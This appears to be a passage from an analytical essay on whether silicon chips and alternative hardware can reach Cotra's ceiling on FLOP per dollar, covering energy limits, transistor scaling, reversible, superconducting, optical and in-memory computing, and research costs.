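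Ordinary computing erases bits constantly. An AND gate takes two bits and outputs a 1 only if both are 1. When the output is 0, the inputs could have been 00, 01 or 10, and the gate has lost the information about which it was. With random inputs, it loses 1.2 bits on average. *The World Model Planning Accelerator (WMPA)* (2026), a design study for a robot's planning chip, applies the same reasoning to memory. Each time the chip overwrites its picture of the world with a new one, it must dissipate at least kT ln 2 of heat for every bit of the old picture that it can't recover from the new one.

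Cotra's ceiling is far from Landauer's limit. The 72 attojoules available for each operation would pay for

7.2 × 10^-17 ÷ (2.9 × 10^-21) = about 25,000 bit erasures

An operation needs far fewer bit erasures. Multiplying two 16-bit numbers to get a 16-bit result loses at least 16 bits. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a note from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, allows ten erasures for an 8-bit operation, which covers some intermediate steps. On that basis, the limit is about 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule, 2,000 times what the ceiling requires.

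Forethought concludes that energy efficiency could improve by about six orders of magnitude before reaching Landauer's limit. Its starting point, 10^13 FLOP per joule, is too high for 8-bit arithmetic. Nvidia's Blackwell chips of the time performed about 4 × 10^12 FLOP per joule, so the remaining gap was nearly seven orders of magnitude. But no conventional chip can approach Landauer's limit, so conventional chips have less room to improve than this gap suggests.

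### Why transistors and wires need more

A transistor stores its 0 or 1 as electric charge behind an energy barrier, and random thermal motion can push the charge over it. Each push succeeds with a probability of about e^(−E/kT), where E is the barrier's height. At Landauer's limit, E = kT ln 2, that probability is one half, so the bit would be too unreliable to use.

An H100 has 80 billion transistors and runs at 1.83 billion cycles per second. If every transistor receives one such push per cycle, there are about 5 × 10^27 chances for an error in a year. Keeping the expected number of errors below one requires a barrier about 64 kT high, or 90 times Landauer's limit. *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026) puts the practical minimum for reliable logic at about 100 kT, or 0.4 attojoules per switch. It adds that neural networks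 tolerate some errors, so a chip that runs them could use less energy per switch.

At 0.4 attojoules per switch, the budget of 72 attojoules allows about 170 switches. Ho and colleagues estimate that a simple 4-bit multiplier needs at least 300 transistors, of which about a tenth switch in each operation. The transistor count grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, so a 16-bit multiplier needs about 4,800 transistors and 480 switches, which would use about 200 attojoules, nearly three times the budget. Additions need far fewer transistors, and counting them as half of all operations lowers the average to about 100 attojoules, which is still too much. The energy needed for reliable switching therefore nearly rules out 10^24 FLOP per dollar at 16 bits, before counting any energy for moving data. Switching for a multiplication would use about 50 attojoules at 8 bits and about 12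 at 4 bits, both within the budget.

Present chips use far more energy than this minimum. In Ho and colleagues' survey, switching a logic gate takes between 100 and 100,000 attojoules. In conventional logic, a transistor loses all its stored energy whenever it switches. That energy rises with the square of the voltage, so lowering the voltage would save a great deal, but the leakage that ended Dennard scaling makes this hard.

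A transistor never turns off completely. At room temperature, its current falls at most tenfold for each 60-millivolt drop in the controlling voltage. At today's 0.7 volts, this leaves an enormous difference between on and off. At 36 millivolts, the theoretical minimum for a working circuit, the current changes only fourfold, so small variations between transistors would cause errors. Lower voltages also slow the circuit, which gives current more time to leak during each operation. Experiments cited by Ho and colleagues found that energy per operation is lowest at about 0.2 volts, but other researchers think practical chips need 0.5 volts. Going from 0.7 to 0.2 volts would cut switching energy about twelvefold.

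Leakage is under control for now. A chip with as many transistors as the H100 would waste 520 watts if it used older flat transistors, which leaked about 10 nanoamperes each. The fin-shaped transistors that manufacturers adopted in the 2010s leak so much less that the total could be as low as a hundredth of a watt.

Wires are a bigger problem. To send a signal, a chip has to charge a wire, and the energy this takes depends on the wire's length and the square of the voltage. Smaller transistors allow shorter wires, but the energy per millimetre hardly changes. The capacitance of a wire depends on its shape and on the insulation around it, not on its absolute size, and has stayed near 2 picofarads per centimetre since at least 2007. At 0.7 volts, charging one micrometre of wire takes

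(2 × 10^-10 farads per metre) × 10^-6 metres × (0.7 volts)² = 98 attojoules

One micrometre of wire would therefore use up more than the whole budget for an operation, and an H100 is about 28 millimetres across.

Reading one bit from DRAM, the separate memory chips next to a processor, takes about 5 picojoules, which would power 70,000 operations at 72 attojoules each. According to *Solid-state transcapacitor, a new gain element for logic, memory and interconnects* (2026), most of the energy goes into wires inside the memory chip and in the package that connects it to the processor. The voltage on those wires cannot fall much as long as ordinary transistors send and receive the signals.

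### Estimates of the limit for silicon

Ho and colleagues combined these costs into an estimate of the best efficiency a CMOS processor could reach. Their model adds the energy of switching transistors to the energy of charging wires:

energy per FLOP = (energy per switch × switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × number of wires × voltage²)

They left out leakage because they found it would remain small, and they gave each quantity a wide range for a future chip that works with 4-bit numbers.

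| Quantity | Most efficient | Least efficient |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per transistor switch (aJ) | 0.03 | 1 |
| Switches per operation | 30 | 3,000 |
| Wires charged per operation | 30 | 3,000 |
| Wire capacitance (picofarads per centimetre) | 0.2 | 2 |
| Average wire length (nanometres) | 12.5 | 190 |
| Voltage | 0.1 | 0.6 |

The midpoints of the ranges, on a logarithmic scale, give about 52 attojoules for transistors and 55 for wires. Ho and colleagues then repeatedly drew random values from the ranges. The geometric mean of the results was 4.7 × 10^15 FLOP per joule at 4 bits, about half of what the midpoints imply, because a single unfavourable value is enough to make an operation use a lot of energy. The standard deviation was 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five either way.

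They divided this by 16 to convert it to 16 bits, assuming that energy rises with the square of the number of bits. The result is 2.9 × 10^14 FLOP per joule, about 200 times the efficiency of the H100. In a summary of the paper, Ho and colleagues estimate the remaining gain at 50-fold to 1,000-fold.

With electricity at five cents per kilowatt-hour, the central estimate falls short of what the ceiling requires by a factor of 48 at 16 bits, 12 at 8 bits and 3 at 4 bits. To close the gap at 16 bits, electricity would have to cost about a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour.

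The estimate is more likely to be too high than too low. It includes the wires inside an arithmetic unit but not moving data to and from memory, which uses much of the energy in a real chip. It also assumes that wire capacitance could fall by up to a factor of ten, although the industry's official roadmap projects no reduction over fifteen years. If capacitance did not fall, the middle values would give an efficiency about half as high.

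The conversion to 16 bits, however, may lower the limit too much. It assumes that a chip performs sixteen times as many operations per second at 4 bits as at 16, but Rubin performs only about nine times as many. With Rubin's ratio, the limit at 16 bits would be 5.4 × 10^14 FLOP per joule, still 26 times too low to reach the ceiling.

Later work has added little independent evidence. Forethought's estimate that the present technology can improve by about two orders of magnitude comes from Ho and colleagues. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* cites Ho and colleagues, among others, for a CMOS minimum of about 100 femtojoules (10^-13 joules) per operation, and concludes that chips are already close to that limit. But Ho and colleagues' central estimate is only 3.4 femtojoules at 16 bits, and Nvidia's Rubin chip uses just 51 femtojoules at 4 bits, so 100 can't be a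 general minimum.

The central estimate leaves room for a 130-fold gain over Rubin at 16 bits. Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, updated in 2026, still puts improvement at roughly 40% a year. Chips would reach the limit around 2041 at that rate, or around 2070 at the much slower 16-bit pace from the H100 to Rubin. Either way, energy would limit progress well before 2100.

### The size of transistors

Chips face a size limit as well as an energy limit, because transistors cannot shrink below the size of a few atoms. In Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* (2022), Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu modelled how the size limit would affect GPUs. They fitted the speeds of 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and found that transistor size and the number of cores explained 95% of the variation in speed (on a logarithmic scale).

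They then extended both trends until each reached a limit. For transistors, the limit was mostly between 0.7 and 3 nanometres. The lower figure is the width of the thinnest part of an experimental transistor from 2020, not much wider than a silicon atom. Once transistors stop shrinking, designers can still fit more cores on a chip by making each core simpler, but a core needs a minimum number of transistors, and the simplest cores in the data had 600,000. In the median forecast, transistors stop shrinking in 2030 and the number of cores stops growing in 2033. The best GPUs then level off at 10^14 to 10^15 FLOP/s for 32-bit operations, without Tensor Cores.

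Rubin is already in this range, at 1.3 × 10^14 FLOP/s, which fits the model's trend. Nvidia's best gaming card of 2020 reached about 3.5 × 10^13 FLOP/s, and doubling every 2.7 years, the model's rate, would have raised that to about 1.6 × 10^14 by 2026. Chips released since 2022 are therefore consistent with the forecast, but they cannot confirm the plateau because it is still several years away.

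Recent chips have also become faster in ways the model does not include. Nvidia builds each Blackwell Ultra GPU from two large pieces of silicon, called dies, which together hold 208 billion transistors. Each die holds 1.3 times as many transistors as the single die of the H100. Most of the increase over the H100 came from using twice as much silicon, which makes a GPU faster without making computation cheaper. The model also leaves out Tensor Cores. Rubin performs 30 times as many operations per second at 16 bits with Tensor Cores as it does at 32 bits without them.

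Hobbhahn and Besiroglu add that the limit implies 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP per dollar, assuming constant prices and three years of use. This figure appears to be a mistake, which matters because it would otherwise strongly support Cotra's ceiling. A chip that runs at 10^14 to 10^15 FLOP/s for three years performs 10^22 to 10^23 operations in total, so the figure is right only if the chip costs one dollar. For a $10,000 chip, the figure would be 10^18 to 10^19 FLOP per dollar, about what AI chips already offer with Tensor Cores.

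If the industry's roadmap is right, shrinking transistors will contribute very little from now on, long before they reach atomic size, so the exact size limit matters less than it may appear. Transistors made with the process labelled "3-nanometre" are about 48 nanometres apart. According to Ho and colleagues, the roadmap shows this spacing falling only to 38 nanometres by 2037, which would fit 1.6 times as many transistors into the same area. *Predicting GPU Performance* does not model energy separately because most estimates based on Landauer's limit lead to similar predictions.

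### Stacking, slower clocks and specialised circuits

Engineers can keep improving silicon chips after transistors stop shrinking, and the largest opportunity is to stack transistors in layers. Nearly all processors have only one layer, but makers of flash memory, the storage in phones, were already selling chips with 144 by 2021. If a processor 30 millimetres square had 100 layers, each with a billion transistors per square millimetre, it would hold 90 trillion transistors, more than 400 times as many as Blackwell Ultra. Epoch AI cites a 2021 estimate that density could still rise between 20-fold and 100-fold, depending on how well stacking works.

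Stacking also shortens wires. If designers divided an H100 into 100 layers, each layer would be less than 3 millimetres across. With layers 40 micrometres thick, the stack would be 4 millimetres high, so the longest connections would shrink from tens of millimetres to a few. Placing memory directly above the circuits that use it would also save energy by shortening the connections between them.

Heat is the main objection to stacking circuits in layers. A chip loses its heat through its surface, and stacking adds circuits without adding much surface. An H100 produces 700 watts from about 8 square centimetres. A hundred such layers would produce 70 kilowatts from the same area. Spreading one H100 over 100 layers would keep the total at 700 watts, but the heat would have to escape through a hundredth of the area. Engineers have demonstrated tiny channels that carry liquid through a chip, so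 heat is not an absolute barrier. But the channels take up space that could hold circuits and wires, and the heat must still be removed from the building.

Memory is much easier to stack than logic, because a chip reads only a small part of its memory at any moment and the rest produces little heat. The number of logic layers can grow only as fast as the energy per operation falls. If that energy fell 100-fold, a stack of 100 layers would run no hotter than a single layer does today. Stacking may make hardware cheaper per operation if manufacturers can add layers for less than the price of separate chips, but it lowers the electricity cost per operation only by shortening the wires.

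A chip that runs more slowly can use a lower voltage, and halving the voltage cuts the switching energy to a quarter. Manufacturers run GPUs fast because the chips are expensive and the electricity is cheap. If chips became cheap enough, owners would buy more of them and run each one slowly. Current data sheets don't show the energy this would save, but Ho and colleagues' estimate already includes voltages as low as 0.1 volts.

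It also includes more specialised circuits. The H100 has about 148,000 transistors for each 16-bit operation it performs in a clock cycle. Even if only a third of them serve 16-bit arithmetic, that third is ten times what a bare multiplier needs. A chip that ran only one kind of AI model could drop some of the extra transistors, and might save up to a factor of ten.

Better packaging, such as the connection between Blackwell's two dies, mainly reduces the cost of moving data. Using several small dies instead of one large one also reduces waste, as Del Sozzo and colleagues point out, because a defect ruins less silicon. These savings are useful but small next to a gap of several thousandfold.

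### How many orders silicon can supply

Hardware will never be free, so a realistic limit must include its cost. Suppose half of each dollar buys electricity at five cents per kilowatt-hour and the other half pays for everything else. The table applies Ho and colleagues' estimate to that case. The last two columns treat their result as a normal distribution in orders of magnitude.

| Number format | FLOP per dollar at the central limit | Orders of magnitude above 2020 | Chance that physics allows 10^23 | Chance that physics allows 10^24 |
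|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 1.1 × 10^22 | 5.0 | 8% | under 1% |
| 8 bits | 4.2 × 10^22 | 5.6 | 30% | 2% |
| 4 bits | 1.7 × 10^23 | 6.2 | 63% | 14% |

*The level in 2020 is 10^17 FLOP per dollar.*

Silicon could provide all six orders of magnitude only if AI developers moved almost entirely to 4-bit numbers without needing more operations. At 8 bits it would fall a little short. Electricity at two cents would add 0.4 orders to every row. If chips drew full power but reached only a third of their peak speed, every row would fall by 0.5 orders, and the energy used by memory would reduce it further. The 16-bit figure of five orders is therefore a reasonable central estimate, give or take nearly one order.

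Buyers have already received part of this gain. Measured from the end of 2025, when a dollar bought 2.8 × 10^18 FLOP, silicon has about 3.6 orders of magnitude left at 16 bits, compared with the 5.6 that Cotra's ceiling requires. Better energy efficiency would supply about 2.2 of those 3.6 orders, and cheaper hardware would have to supply the other 1.4. At five cents per kilowatt-hour, a 1,400-watt chip uses about $600 of electricity a year. For hardware to cost no more than electricity over six years of use, the chip, its server and its share of the building would together have to cost less than $3,700. The H100, which draws half as much power, sold for $30,000 without a server.

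## Could another kind of hardware pass the limits of silicon?

Other kinds of hardware could in principle pass silicon's limits, but none yet does ordinary arithmetic more cheaply than a silicon chip. The leading prototypes save energy, which is a small part of the cost of computation, and most need more hardware for each operation. History gives some reason to expect a successor to silicon by 2100, but little basis for predicting when it will arrive or how cheap it will be.

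### The argument from past transitions

The best-known version of the argument comes from the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. The argument has three steps:

1. Computing has used five kinds of hardware in turn: mechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, single transistors and integrated circuits.
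2. Each kind improved until it approached its limits, and the next kind then took over and kept the price falling.
3. Integrated circuits are approaching their limits, so a sixth kind will take over.

The sequence is correct, but it contains only four transitions, and even that number depends on what counts as a new kind of hardware. *Moore's Law over 125 years*, a 2023 update of the chart and one of several versions in circulation, uses colour to show a shift from GPUs to more specialised chips. Both are integrated circuits, and if a shift between them counts, a transition happens every decade or two. Counting only changes in the switching device would leave three transitions, the last in the 1950s, because integrated circuits are made of transistors.

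People also chose computing as an example after seeing its price keep falling, which is why its chart is famous. Airliners fly at about the speed they did in the 1960s, so people don't cite them as evidence that a new technology always arrives in time to replace one that has reached its limits.

The record does not fit the second step well. According to Nordhaus's figures, which AI Impacts summarises, computer performance grew by less than 30% a year in the 1960s and 1970s, when integrated circuits were replacing single transistors. It grew by about 80% a year in the two decades after 1980, when integrated circuits had no successor. The fastest progress therefore came from improving one kind of hardware. Engineers also didn't have to wait for relays to stop improving before they adopted vacuum tubes, which switch faster because they have no moving parts. A slowdown in silicon makes it easier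 for rival hardware to catch up, but engineers still have to develop that hardware.

The main evidence against the third step is how long integrated circuits have dominated. Kurzweil held that the time between such shifts was halving every decade, but integrated circuits have lasted about sixty years, roughly twice as long as relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors put together. He also expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over in the 2010s, but transistor density is still rising, though slowly. Lee (2026) reports in *We Thought Computer Chips Were Running Out of Room* that IBM's newest experimental chip is nearly twice as dense as the one it presented in 2021, and that IBM thinks the new chip could reach the market within about five years.

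IBM's design stacks transistors vertically, so three-dimensional circuits are arriving as a refinement of silicon and are still subject to its energy limits. The essay's other candidates included optical, DNA and quantum computing. None of them has displaced silicon a quarter of a century later, but new candidates keep appearing. The British research agency ARIA presented one, Normal Computing's "thermodynamic" chip, in *Developing a world-first thermodynamic computing chip* (March 2026).

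Integrated circuits have dominated computing since around 1965. If 2026 is equally likely to fall at any point in their period of dominance, the chance that a successor replaces them by 2100 is 74 ÷ (61 + 74), or 55%. Cotra's curve reaches the central estimate of silicon's limit at 16 bits, about 10^22 FLOP per dollar, in 2062, and the chance of a successor by then is 37%. The successor would also have to make computation another 90 times cheaper to reach the ceiling. These crude odds ignore everything known about the candidates, but they reflect the past more fairly than near-certainty of a successor would.

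### Curves that accelerate

Kurzweil found that even on a logarithmic scale, where steady exponential growth is a straight line, the 49 machines formed an upward curve. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. The essay fits this formula, in calculations per second:

speed per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900) ÷ 100) − 11)

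The doubling time keeps shrinking because the year appears in an exponent inside another exponent. If hardware runs for three years at a third of its peak speed, the curve passes Cotra's ceiling in about 2033.

The forum post *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* (2023) revived the idea. It added one graphics card to the old chart, AMD's RX 7600, which performed 21.4 × 10^12 operations per second for $270, and drew a new curve by eye. On that curve, price-performance was doubling every 0.93 years in 2023. The post projected a roughly 1,000-fold rise by 2030, compared with about tenfold if growth stayed exponential. Its main argument was that a trend fitted to recent years captures only one kind of hardware, whose progress eventually flattens, and so misses the jump to the next.

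The curve does not support a 1,000-fold gain. Doubling every 0.93 years for seven years gives about 180-fold, and Kurzweil's formula, in which the doubling time keeps shrinking, gives about 260-fold. The author described the 1,000-fold figure as rough and would not have gone below a hundredfold.

Commenters raised stronger objections. One asked for a theoretical reason to expect acceleration, given that transistors cannot be smaller than atoms and that erasing bits takes energy. A former chip designer used Wikipedia's list of computing prices to show that progress had slowed. Price-performance rose a hundredfold in the six years to 2003, but the next two hundredfold gains took nine and then eleven years. The author replied that economies of scale and better manufacturing could cut prices even if chips stopped improving. One commenter estimated that Nvidia's prices could fall about tenfold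 if its chips were no longer scarce. But AMD, which made the card on the chart, had little room to cut prices in 2023, when it made an operating profit of only $0.4 billion on revenue of $23 billion.

Another commenter asked how the curve would have performed on past data. The 2001 formula can be tested against data from later years, since it was written before those data existed.

| | Early 2023 | End of 2025 | Gain |
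|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's formula | 1.2 × 10^16 | 1.0 × 10^17 | 8.5-fold |
| Average AI chip sold, at 8 bits | 7.0 × 10^13 | 1.8 × 10^14 | 2.5-fold |

*Operations per second per $1,000. The second row converts Epoch AI's figures.*

The formula's prediction was about 170 times too high by early 2023 and 570 times too high by the end of 2025. Converting to 2001 dollars would nearly halve both gaps, but they would still widen. Epoch AI's growth rate of 49% a year gives a 16-fold gain over seven years, close to the plain exponential's prediction. To reach a thousandfold gain by the end of 2030, price-performance would now have to double every seven months for five years.

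The formula also fails well before 2100. For that year, it gives about 2 × 10^58 calculations per second for $1,000. If each calculation erased just one bit, Landauer's limit would require more power than a hundred billion Suns produce. Kurzweil nevertheless wrote that computing would not approach its physical limits this century.

The acceleration in the twentieth century came partly from faster clocks and mass production, which the industry cannot repeat on the same scale. Tuomi observes in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* that popular versions of Moore's law had spread far beyond Moore's own assumptions. As the forum post argues, a forecast from a short trend can miss a new kind of hardware. But an accelerating curve contains no information about that hardware either, and anyone who extrapolates it is assuming that the hardware will arrive.

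### Saving energy and lowering the price

Most alternatives to silicon are meant to use less energy, but saving energy currently does little to lower the price of a FLOP. It would matter most if chips were nearly free. Velaura AI (2026), a company that sells low-power chip designs, estimates that halving the power of a 1,000-watt AI chip saves about $1,300 of electricity in three years. That is about 5% of the price of an H100, which cost about $26,000 in 2025. At that price, a rival chip that used half the energy but cost 10% more to buy would be more expensive overall after three years.

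The saving is larger if it includes cooling and power equipment. It is larger still where a data centre cannot get more electricity, because efficient chips let the owner do more computing with the same supply. But those benefits depend on the site, and a new device must also keep the hardware cost of each operation low. If a device costs the same as a silicon chip but runs at a tenth of the speed, its hardware cost per operation is ten times as high.

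### Reversible computing

Reversible computing is the only main candidate that could pass Landauer's limit, because it avoids erasing information. A reversible circuit keeps enough information to recover each step's inputs from its outputs. To save energy in practice, it must also move electric charge gradually, which engineers call adiabatic operation.

An ordinary chip connects each wire suddenly to a fixed voltage V. If the wire has capacitance C, charging it turns ½CV² of energy into heat, however good the transistor. An adiabatic circuit instead raises the voltage gradually over a time T, and later lets the charge flow back into the power supply. Łukowski, Pyrzowski and Todri-Sanial (2026), in *Evaluating Positive Feedback Adiabatic Logic in 16nm FinFET with a Realistic Power-Clock*, give the energy lost, where R is the resistance of the path:

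energy lost = (2RC ÷ T) × ½CV²

The formula holds when T is much longer than RC. Doubling T then halves the loss, and in an ideal circuit the loss has no minimum.

The London company Vaire Computing has built a chip called Ice River on these principles. In an August 2025 test, it used about 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. Vaire's Michael Frank says it was the first chip to combine reversible logic with an on-chip power supply that recovers energy. eeNews Europe's *Vaire tips reversible resonator circuit to recycle 50% of energy* reports that Vaire concentrated on the power supply and kept the logic simple, so later chips should do better. Still, a 30% saving is only 0.15 orders of magnitude.

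Simulations suggest larger savings. Łukowski and colleagues simulated adiabatic gates in a commercial 16-nanometre process and found that they used as little as about a fifth of the energy of conventional ones. This result was for reduced clock speeds and raised voltages, and lowering the voltage could save energy in a conventional circuit too. *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026) analyses a circuit that would recycle 29/30 of its energy from one clock cycle to the next, a saving of 1.5 orders of magnitude.

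With real transistors, two losses remain however slowly the circuit runs. The transistors stop conducting when the supply falls below a threshold voltage, so the last of the charge cannot return and becomes heat. The simulated gates also partly charged the wrong output before settling, a loss that Łukowski and colleagues believe nobody had described before.

The gates also need more hardware. The simulated inverter has six transistors instead of the usual two, and a circuit that multiplies two 2-bit numbers has 66. Each signal needs a second wire carrying its opposite, and one of the two wires charges in every cycle even if the data has not changed. The power supply must produce four carefully timed waves, and *RENESIS* (2026), which describes a tool for designing adiabatic circuits, warns that an inefficient supply loses all the energy the logic saves. It also notes that an energy figure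 for such a circuit means little without the circuit's speed, because any adiabatic circuit has a lower figure when it runs more slowly.

Vaire's co-founder Hannah Earley argues that AI can tolerate slow chips because it divides its work among many of them. In an interview with FirstPrinciples, she says that a chip running at half speed draws a quarter of the power, so two of them can do the work of one full-speed chip with half the electricity. But the owner has to buy two chips instead of one.

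A simple model shows when that trade pays. Suppose, generously, that a reversible chip matches an ordinary one in price, speed and energy use at full speed. Running it *s* times more slowly spreads its purchase price over *s* times fewer operations and divides the energy for each by *s*:

cost per operation = hardware cost × *s* + electricity cost ÷ *s*

The total is lowest when *s*² equals electricity cost divided by hardware cost. An H100 costs about ten times as much as the electricity it uses in five years, so slowing it down would only raise the total. Even if hardware and electricity cost the same, slowing down would save nothing. Cutting the total tenfold would require electricity at full speed to cost 400 times as much as the hardware, and chips to run twenty times more slowly. Hardware would have to become about 4,000 times cheaper relative to electricity than it is now.

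Reversible computing could therefore remove the energy limit on the price of a FLOP, but only once chips were almost free. A design that saved energy without slowing down would avoid this trade-off, but results so far show at most a modest gain of that kind.

### Superconducting logic

Superconductors carry current without resistance when they are very cold. Superconducting logic replaces transistors with Josephson junctions, in which a thin barrier separates two superconductors, and represents bits as pulses of magnetic flux. This would lift two of silicon's limits, because the wires lose almost no energy and a junction can switch with about 0.2 attojoules, while a present-day silicon gate needs at least 100.

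Refrigeration cancels most of the advantage. The circuits run at about 4 kelvin, and even a perfect refrigerator would need 74 joules of work to move one joule of heat from that temperature to a room at 300 kelvin. Real ones need several hundred. If cooling takes 300 joules for each joule of heat removed, each switch uses about 60 attojoules. A 16-bit multiplication would then use about 29 femtojoules if it takes 480 switches, as in the estimate for silicon. That is far less than the 450 or so femtojoules that Nvidia's Rubin uses per 16-bit operation, but well above the central estimate of 3.4 femtojoules for the best possible silicon chip.

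Adiabatic superconducting circuits use much less energy per switch and could pass that limit. Researchers at Yokohama National University built a small microprocessor of this kind, with about 20,000 junctions, and estimated in 2020 that the technology could be about 80 times as efficient as conventional chips, even counting the energy used for cooling. In 2025 the start-up Snowcap Compute made a less ambitious forecast of about 25 times the performance per watt of the best existing chips, also counting cooling, and planned to have a first basic chip by the end of 2026.

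The difficulty is fitting enough devices on a chip. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra has 208 billion transistors, ten million times as many devices as the Yokohama processor. Superconducting circuits are much harder to shrink than transistors because they need loops large enough to hold the magnetic flux, and dense superconducting memory is even harder to make. An AI model's weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts, would have to be stored in ordinary memory and sent to the cold processor. Even a very efficient processor could easily cost more per FLOP than a GPU if it stores so little and needs a refrigerator.

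### Analogue multiplication, with light or inside memory

AI models multiply matrices, which are tables of numbers, and a digital chip needs thousands of transistors to multiply each pair of numbers. An analogue device represents the numbers as physical quantities, such as brightness or voltage, and gets the result from how those quantities combine.

In an optical multiplier, the inputs are beams of light that pass through components, each transmitting a chosen fraction of the light. This multiplies each input by a weight, and a detector adds up the light that arrives. Light does not have to charge a wire, so optical multipliers would lift the limit that wires impose on silicon chips.

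Computing inside memory uses electricity in a similar way. A grid of memory cells stores each weight as a conductance, which is how easily current flows. The current through each cell equals the voltage on its row times the cell's conductance, and the currents in each column add up. Because the weights never leave the memory, this would avoid the bottleneck of memory bandwidth, which has grown slowly by Del Sozzo and colleagues' measurements.

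Both methods have to convert between digital and analogue signals at the edges. Multiplying a list of *N* numbers by an *N* × *N* matrix takes about 2*N*² operations but only 2*N* conversions, so:

conversion energy per operation = energy of one conversion ÷ *N*

If a conversion takes one picojoule, a grid with 256 rows and columns uses 3.9 femtojoules per operation on conversions alone. The grid would need about 14,000 rows and columns to get down to the 72 attojoules that Cotra's ceiling allows with electricity at five cents per kilowatt-hour. Greater precision makes this harder, because each extra bit takes roughly four times the energy when random noise limits the converter.

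Optical processors can already run real AI models. In 2025 the American company Lightmatter described one in *Nature* that performed 65.5 × 10^12 operations per second in a 16-bit format, using 78 watts of electrical power and 1.6 watts of light. That is 8 × 10^11 operations per joule, a little over half the efficiency of an H100 at 16 bits. The prototype showed that light can do the arithmetic accurately enough for these models, but not that it saves energy in a complete system. Optical components also can't be much smaller than the wavelength of light, about a micrometre, whereas transistors sit 48 nanometres apart. A square millimetre of chip therefore holds far fewer optical multipliers than electronic ones.

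Converters have long been the weak point of in-memory chips too. The VLSI Symposium's *Technical Tip Sheet* (2022) describes a Georgia Tech design that removed the usual converters and became 11.6 times as energy-efficient. In 2025 the American start-up EnCharge AI announced an in-memory laptop chip that it said could perform 200 × 10^12 low-precision operations per second on 8.25 watts. That is 2.4 × 10^13 operations per joule, or 2.5 times Rubin's efficiency at 8 bits and 1.3 times its efficiency at 4 bits.

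In-memory chips are hard to make cheaply because every weight needs its own cell, which calculates only when the model uses that weight. A GPU keeps its weights in cheap memory and uses the same arithmetic circuits for all of them. Training a model on in-memory chips is harder than running a finished one, because training rewrites the weights repeatedly and some kinds of memory cell drift or wear out. The technique is therefore likely to lower the cost of using AI models before it lowers the cost of training them, but Cotra's forecast concerns training.

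### Quantum computers

Quantum computers do not make ordinary FLOP cheaper. They solve certain problems, such as factoring large numbers or simulating molecules, in far fewer steps than a conventional computer, but they don't reduce the number of steps in ordinary addition and multiplication, and each step is much slower and more expensive. Their basic units are so prone to error that a reliable operation may take hundreds or thousands of them working together. Even a machine that performed a million reliable operations per second would be a billion times slower than an H100.

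## Can the chip industry afford to keep cutting the cost?

The chip industry can probably afford enough research to bring silicon close to its physical limits by 2100, even though each gain takes more work than the last. Savings that don't depend on better chips are much smaller. If Nvidia gave up nearly all its profit and buyers kept their hardware four times as long, computation would become only about four times cheaper. Faster research, including research by AI systems, would mainly make silicon stop improving sooner.

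### More research for each doubling

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured how much research it takes to sustain Moore's law. They use this definition:

research productivity = growth rate of the technology ÷ effective number of researchers

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures the chip industry's progress by transistor density, which doubles every two years, a growth rate of 35% a year with continuous compounding. It counts researchers by dividing the research spending of chipmakers and equipment suppliers by the wage of a highly skilled worker, so money spent on laboratories counts as extra researchers. Between the early 1970s and 2014, density kept doubling at almost the same pace, but the number of researchers rose 18-fold. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 18, or about 7% a year.

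Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a comment on an early draft, disputes that this makes ideas "harder" to find. It argues that after 25 doublings, the next one adds about 32 million times as many transistors to the same area as the first did, so needing 25 times as many people (the draft's figure) is no surprise. That is fair if one counts transistors, but a forecast in orders of magnitude depends on the number of doublings, and each doubling now takes far more work.

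The figures also give a rough price for future gains. Density rose by about 6.5 orders of magnitude while the research needed for each doubling rose 18-fold, so every tenfold gain made the next doubling about 1.56 times as expensive. Put another way, the research needed grows as density to the power of 0.19. Suppose that FLOP per dollar follows the same rule and that today's research produces a doubling every 2.5 years, a continuous growth rate of 0.277 a year. A gain of *G* then takes

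years of research at today's level = (G^0.19 − 1) ÷ (0.19 × 0.277)

Cotra's ceiling is 5.6 orders of magnitude above the level at the end of 2025. Reaching it would take about 208 years of research at today's rate. To get there by 2100, the industry would have to do an average of 2.8 times as much research as it does now. It could do that if the number of researchers grew by 2.4% a year, about a third of the historical rate.

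That seems affordable. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023), Tom Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated spending on hardware research at about $100 billion a year. Growth of 2.4% a year would raise this sixfold by 2100, to about half a percent of what the world economy produces today. Using the draft's figure of 25 instead of 18 would raise the requirement from 208 years to about 250, which makes little difference.

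The calculation applies a rule about transistor density to a price that also depends on memory, design and profit. A more serious weakness is that it includes no physical limit, so it can show only that diminishing returns alone don't make the ceiling unreachable.

### The cost of a factory

Conversable Economist (2025), an economics blog, reports that Gordon Moore credited Arthur Rock, a member of Intel's board, with the rule that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. This can't continue until 2100, because it would multiply the cost of a factory by more than 400,000, to about a hundred times the world economy's present yearly output.

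The cost per wafer matters more than the cost of a whole factory, because a bigger factory also makes more chips. The cost per wafer is rising too, though more slowly. *Foundry Economics in the AI Age* (Bajarin, 2026) uses a model of manufacturing costs to estimate that capacity for 50,000 wafers a month cost about $16 billion in the "5-nanometre" generation, which entered production in 2020, and costs $28 to $30 billion in the newest ones. (Generation names no longer correspond to any dimension of the transistor.) If the owner writes off a factory over five years, the equipment and building add about $5,000 to the cost of each wafer in the older generation and nearly $10,000 in the newer ones.

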